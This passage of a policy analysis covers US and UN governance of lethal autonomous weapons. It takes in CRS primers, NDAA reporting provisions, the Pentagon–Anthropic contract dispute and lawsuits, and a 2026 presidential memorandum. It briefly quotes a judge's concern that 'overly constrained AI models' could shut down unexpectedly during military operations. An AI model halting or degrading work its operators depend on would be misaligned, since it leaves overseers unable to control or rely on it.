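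A United Nations transcript records the GGE's chair telling a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, called the agreement an important step. But governments still disagreed about the text's purpose. Another United Nations transcript records Türkiye insisting that the text's references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards and that the group's work should not be a step towards a treaty.

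### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 with a proposal from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to start negotiations. Le Poidevin (2026) reported that day, in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose binding rules. By midweek, 98 states backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

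Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, gives the fullest account of what followed in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). According to Løvold, the proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its key passages were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it was reduced to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, delegates considered a text under which they would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the first had been changed to "elaborate"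 and the second deleted.

Løvold blames both the United States and Russia in his headline and describes both as gradually weakening the text, but in his account Russia made the last refusals. ABC News also reports that advocacy groups saw the obstruction as largely Russian, though it says the United States wants fewer restrictions too. The evidence supports the claim that the United States helped weaken the proposal, but not that it alone would have vetoed the final version with "negotiate" in it.

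The parties now have until 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and they have left open whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty. A report by the GGE on LAWS (2022) shows that the 2021 conference had already told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Moving from possible measures to an instrument is a small advance for five years of talks.

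### What the primer leaves out

Sayler's March 2026 edition came too early to cover the September and November meetings. But the General Assembly's December 2025 vote was nearly four months old by then, and she mentions none of the three votes. Members of Congress would not learn from the primer that the United States had reversed its position. They would learn that it opposes a ban, but not that it also resists binding rules short of one.

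The ban figures are also old. The Congressional Research Service was already giving them as about 30 countries and 165 organizations in December 2020. The 98 states of November 2026 are a separate count, because a binding instrument could regulate some weapons without banning all of them, but 30 is still far below the number of governments seeking new law. Some positions have also changed. Belgium, which the Congressional Research Service listed in 2019 among 12 opponents of a preemptive ban, in 2026 co-sponsored the proposal to negotiate.

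The December 2020 edition also included a question for Congress about what role the United States should play in the talks, and whether it should support the status quo, a political declaration, regulation or a ban. Sayler dropped that question from the March 2026 edition, the year the GGE's mandate ended and governments had to decide what to do next. The new questions about restrictions and the pace of development concern only what the United States does with its own weapons.

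Sayler's later edition of the companion briefing, IF11294, keeps the question about the U.S. role and sets out the Russian and Chinese positions. China supports banning the use of LAWS but not their development. It defines LAWS as indiscriminate weapons that nobody can supervise or stop, which is so narrow that existing law would already forbid them. The briefing also cites a Defense Innovation Board report, omitted from the primer, that the United States developed LAWS in the 1980s and no longer has them. This edition of the briefing probably dates from after January 2023, since it quotes the directive's newer phrase "an operator". The December 2020 primer lists IF11294 as further reading, but the March 2026 primer does not. CRS may have stopped maintaining the briefing, or Sayler may have removed the reference.

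## Congress, the Anthropic dispute and the pending revision, 2023 to 2026

The directive is the Department of Defense's (DOD) own policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. Lawmakers have left that power alone, but they have required DOD to tell them more through three provisions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law in which Congress sets defense policy. The Congressional Research Service describes all three in the March 2026 primer.

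| Provision | When it applies | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|
| Section 251, fiscal 2024 NDAA | DOD changes the directive | A description of the change and the reasons for it, within 30 days |
| Section 1066, fiscal 2025 NDAA | Every year through 2029 | A "comprehensive report on the approval and deployment" of LAWS |
| Section 1061, fiscal 2026 NDAA | DOD issues a waiver under the directive | Notice of the waiver |

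Under section 251, Congress learns what changed in the directive and why, but possibly only after the change has been made. The defense committees can then question officials or propose a law, but the section gives them no power to delay the change. The section also covers only changes to the directive itself, so DOD could exempt more supervised weapons without notifying Congress by interpreting the word "defending" in their exemption more broadly.

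Section 1066 could be the most revealing of the three, because a full account of approvals would show whether any weapon has passed senior-level review. What the report covers will depend on how DOD defines LAWS. Officials could leave out the Phalanx if they exclude supervised weapons, as Sayler does, but they should include it if they count any autonomous weapon system that can kill.

Section 1061 requires the Defense Department to notify Congress when it waives the review for a weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the review in an emergency, and without Section 1061 Congress might not find out until the next yearly report, if at all. Congress wrote the requirement into the U.S. Code, and Sayler gives no expiry date for it.

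Suppose the Army builds the tank-hunting munition from the earlier example. None of the three provisions, as Sayler describes them, clearly covers the laboratory stage. If the senior reviewers approve the munition, the approval should appear in the next yearly report, and if the deputy secretary waives the review, Congress should get a notice. But if the Army later decides for itself that using the munition against rocket launchers in a town needs no new review, there would be no new approval or waiver to report. There would also be none for a supervised gun that defends an uncrewed supply robot and targets only equipment, because the 2023 text exempts such a gun from review.

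DOD must send these notices and reports to Congress but need not publish them. Sayler cites no report submitted under section 1066, though DOD may have sent the committees reports that they have not released. A public list of approved weapons would have let her say more firmly whether the United States has LAWS.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 DOD awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Sayler explains how Anthropic's contract led to a dispute in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Congressional Research Service Insight (IN12669) first published on 13 March 2026. The military had reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked how the military was using its models, and officials began to worry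 that the company might try to restrict this use. They asked Anthropic and other AI companies to allow the military to use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

The refusal mattered because U.S. policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so "all lawful purposes" could include them. Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit than the directive sets. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to run them.

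The government's reply was mostly about who decides how the military uses AI. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, who said the military needed full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, and that operational control belonged to the president and the Defense Department, "not a tech company".

Both sides could be right, since Claude might be too unreliable to run a weapon and the decision might still belong to officials whom voters can hold to account. The directive is meant to address both points by requiring realistic testing before fielding, which an unreliable weapon should fail. But Anthropic would have to trust a review whose results outsiders cannot see. The argument also seems to have been about future uses, since Sayler writes that DOD is not publicly known to be using Claude or any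 other frontier model within autonomous weapons.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts because of risks such as spying or sabotage. He used two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, which have reached opposite results.

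Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of the company for criticizing it, and had no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company. At a hearing in July, government lawyers had argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that DOD cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. Their argument was about the risk of sabotage, but it is awkward for DOD because the department's own directive requires it to test AI weapons thoroughly before using them.

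The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to it. Morse bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. Neither ruling decides whether AI is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

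### What Sayler told Congress about the dispute

Sayler describes the directive more accurately in the Insight than in the primer. She uses the directive's term, "autonomous weapon systems", instead of "LAWS", and puts the outdated words "a human" in square brackets when she quotes the definition. The Congressional Research Service published this version of the Insight thirteen days before the March edition of the primer, so Sayler had already noticed the change but did not carry it over to the primer. Both documents still contrast autonomous weapons with supervised ones.

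She also explains human judgment more plainly in the Insight. She adds that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously", and that the standard does not mean there is a human in the loop. A legislator who had read only news reports about human control would learn more from the Insight's two sentences than from the primer's paragraph.

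The Congressional Research Service's update of 21 April appears to misstate the effect of a court order. Sayler writes that the Washington court undid Judge Lin's March injunction when it refused, on 8 April, to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The two cases concern separate designations under separate laws, so the April order left one designation in force while the injunction still applied to the other. Lin ruled for Anthropic in August.

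Sayler gives Congress three main options. It could write the directive's requirements into law, require more notices about autonomous weapons or AI models, or restrict funds for the weapons or for particular military uses of AI.

Of these, more notices would be the easiest to pass, and Congress has already required notices three times, but a notice does not stop DOD from acting. (The Insight mentions only two of the three requirements. It still omitted the notice of waivers in April, after the primer had included it.) Writing the directive into law would prevent DOD on its own from dropping the senior-level review, but if Congress copied the present text, the exemptions and the flexible standard of human judgment would also become harder to change. Restricting funds would be the strongest measure, but Congress would first have to specify which weapons it meant, and the primer and the directive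 use different categories.

Sayler also points out that Congress has not legislated on DOD's use of AI models or on the models' reliability. The lack of a statute on either point helps explain why the two sides fought over the terms of a contract.

### "Initiate or accelerate" becomes "slow or accelerate"

The primer's closing questions changed over the same period. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service asked to what extent the United States should "initiate or accelerate" its own development of LAWS. In March 2026 it asked whether to "slow or accelerate" it. The new wording seems to imply that development has begun, since only ongoing work can be slowed.

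A second edit has a similar effect. The 2025 question about reviews and legal standards began "If the United States chooses to develop LAWS". Sayler removed that condition in 2026 and asked only whether current reviews and standards are sufficient. Both questions now go slightly further than the body of the primer, where she writes that officials have not confirmed any development. The edits should not be read as disclosing such development, because "accelerate" was already there in 2025, and she may only have wanted to give members who favor restraint an option that the old wording lacked.

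The 2025 edition already included the question of what restrictions, if any, there should be on developing or using LAWS. In 2026 Sayler made this a separate question and added an example, "restrictions on the use of LAWS without human involvement". The Anthropic dispute seems to have prompted the change, since she had published the Insight two weeks earlier and lists it first among the primer's further resources.

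The phrase "human involvement" in the example is ambiguous. If it means that a person decides to deploy the weapon and judges that its use will be lawful, the directive already requires this, and a law would mainly prevent DOD from dropping the requirement. If it means that a person approves each target, the weapon would no longer be a LAWS as Sayler defines the term, and the restriction would amount to a ban on using LAWS. A member who wants to turn the question into a bill has to choose between these meanings.

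### Who uses the primer?

There is little documented evidence that members of Congress or courts rely on the primer. The clearest official citation is in the first version of CRS's own Insight, which referred readers to the primer for more about U.S. policy. The April version omits that sentence. Outside government, Human Rights Watch quoted the primer in 2023 but gave the wrong date.

The Anthropic litigation is a natural place to look for citations of the primer, because the judges needed to know what U.S. policy on lethal autonomous weapons was. The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic that overlaps with the primer in subject. They argue that a person must judge whether each use of force is proportionate and spares noncombatants, and that autonomous weapons therefore can never meet the conditions of a just war. Their list of authorities includes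 the Catechism, a papal encyclical and safety research by the self-driving car company Waymo, but not the primer. More than a dozen other groups and individuals filed briefs in the case, and some of those briefs may cite the primer.

The three reporting laws concern the same directive as the primer, and Sayler was already asking in 2019 whether existing reviews were enough. This overlap shows only that she and the lawmakers were interested in the same subject. Legislative aides can read a two-page briefing or call its author without leaving a public record, so the lack of citations is weak evidence that nobody uses the primer.

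### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Some members of Congress wanted to go beyond reporting. Sayler notes in the Insight that lawmakers had called for Congress to set rules on military AI or autonomous weapons, and links to a post by Senator Mark Kelly. The Congressional Research Service's April update lists a Senate bill, S. 4113, as related legislation but does not describe its provisions.

The annual defense bill is a more likely route into law than a separate bill. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the committee approved its version on 4 June 2026, after heated debates about the Iran war and other issues. The Senate's version is S. 4784, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. In July, the Arms Control Association published *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The panel's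 approval suggests that senators were no longer satisfied with notices alone. Relations between Congress and the Pentagon were already poor, and Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) describes a year of public disagreements between them.

The Senate panel's rules are best treated as a proposal for now, because it is uncertain whether they survived or whether the bill had become law by early December 2026. The full Senate can remove a provision the panel approved, and so can the negotiators who reconcile the two chambers' bills.

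### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, the day after the House committee's vote, President Trump ordered DOD to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about getting AI into the military and intelligence agencies faster. The memorandum also requires DOD to review the directive every year because AI is changing quickly.

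Trump did not specify what the new text should contain, but it must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's general policy, whose requirements are in tension. Agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a program manager might call the senior-level review such a barrier. But agencies must also make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A munition that has lost its radio link would have as much difficulty meeting a strict reading of this definition as meeting the Pentagon's own principle that AI be governable.

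The memorandum does not contain the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so DOD could keep, reword or replace that standard and still argue that it had followed the order. Dropping human oversight would be harder to defend, because Trump criticizes rival countries in the memorandum for using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight.

The memorandum also addresses the Anthropic dispute without naming the company. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that observers largely consider this rule a response to the Anthropic case. If it works as intended, AI companies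 will have less power to limit how the military uses their models. The remaining limits will have to come from the law, the directive and commanders, so the directive would matter more than it did when Anthropic signed its contract.

Some of the new policy may never become public, because the White House also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, due within the same 90 days. If officials put rules for autonomous weapons in the annex and left the directive unchanged, section 251 probably would not require them to notify Congress, because it applies to changes to the directive.

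If DOD met the September deadline, it owed Congress a description of the changes and its reasons by early October. News outlets do not appear to have reported a new version of the directive, but DOD could have issued one without publicity. The March 2026 primer predates the memorandum and describes only the 2023 directive. CRS may have revised the primer since, though no later edition has been found.

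The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials intend to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command operating in an initial form by 1 October. They plan to consult Congress about the command's legal powers by the end of December. If lawmakers do not act, officials expect Hegseth to delegate the powers he already has.
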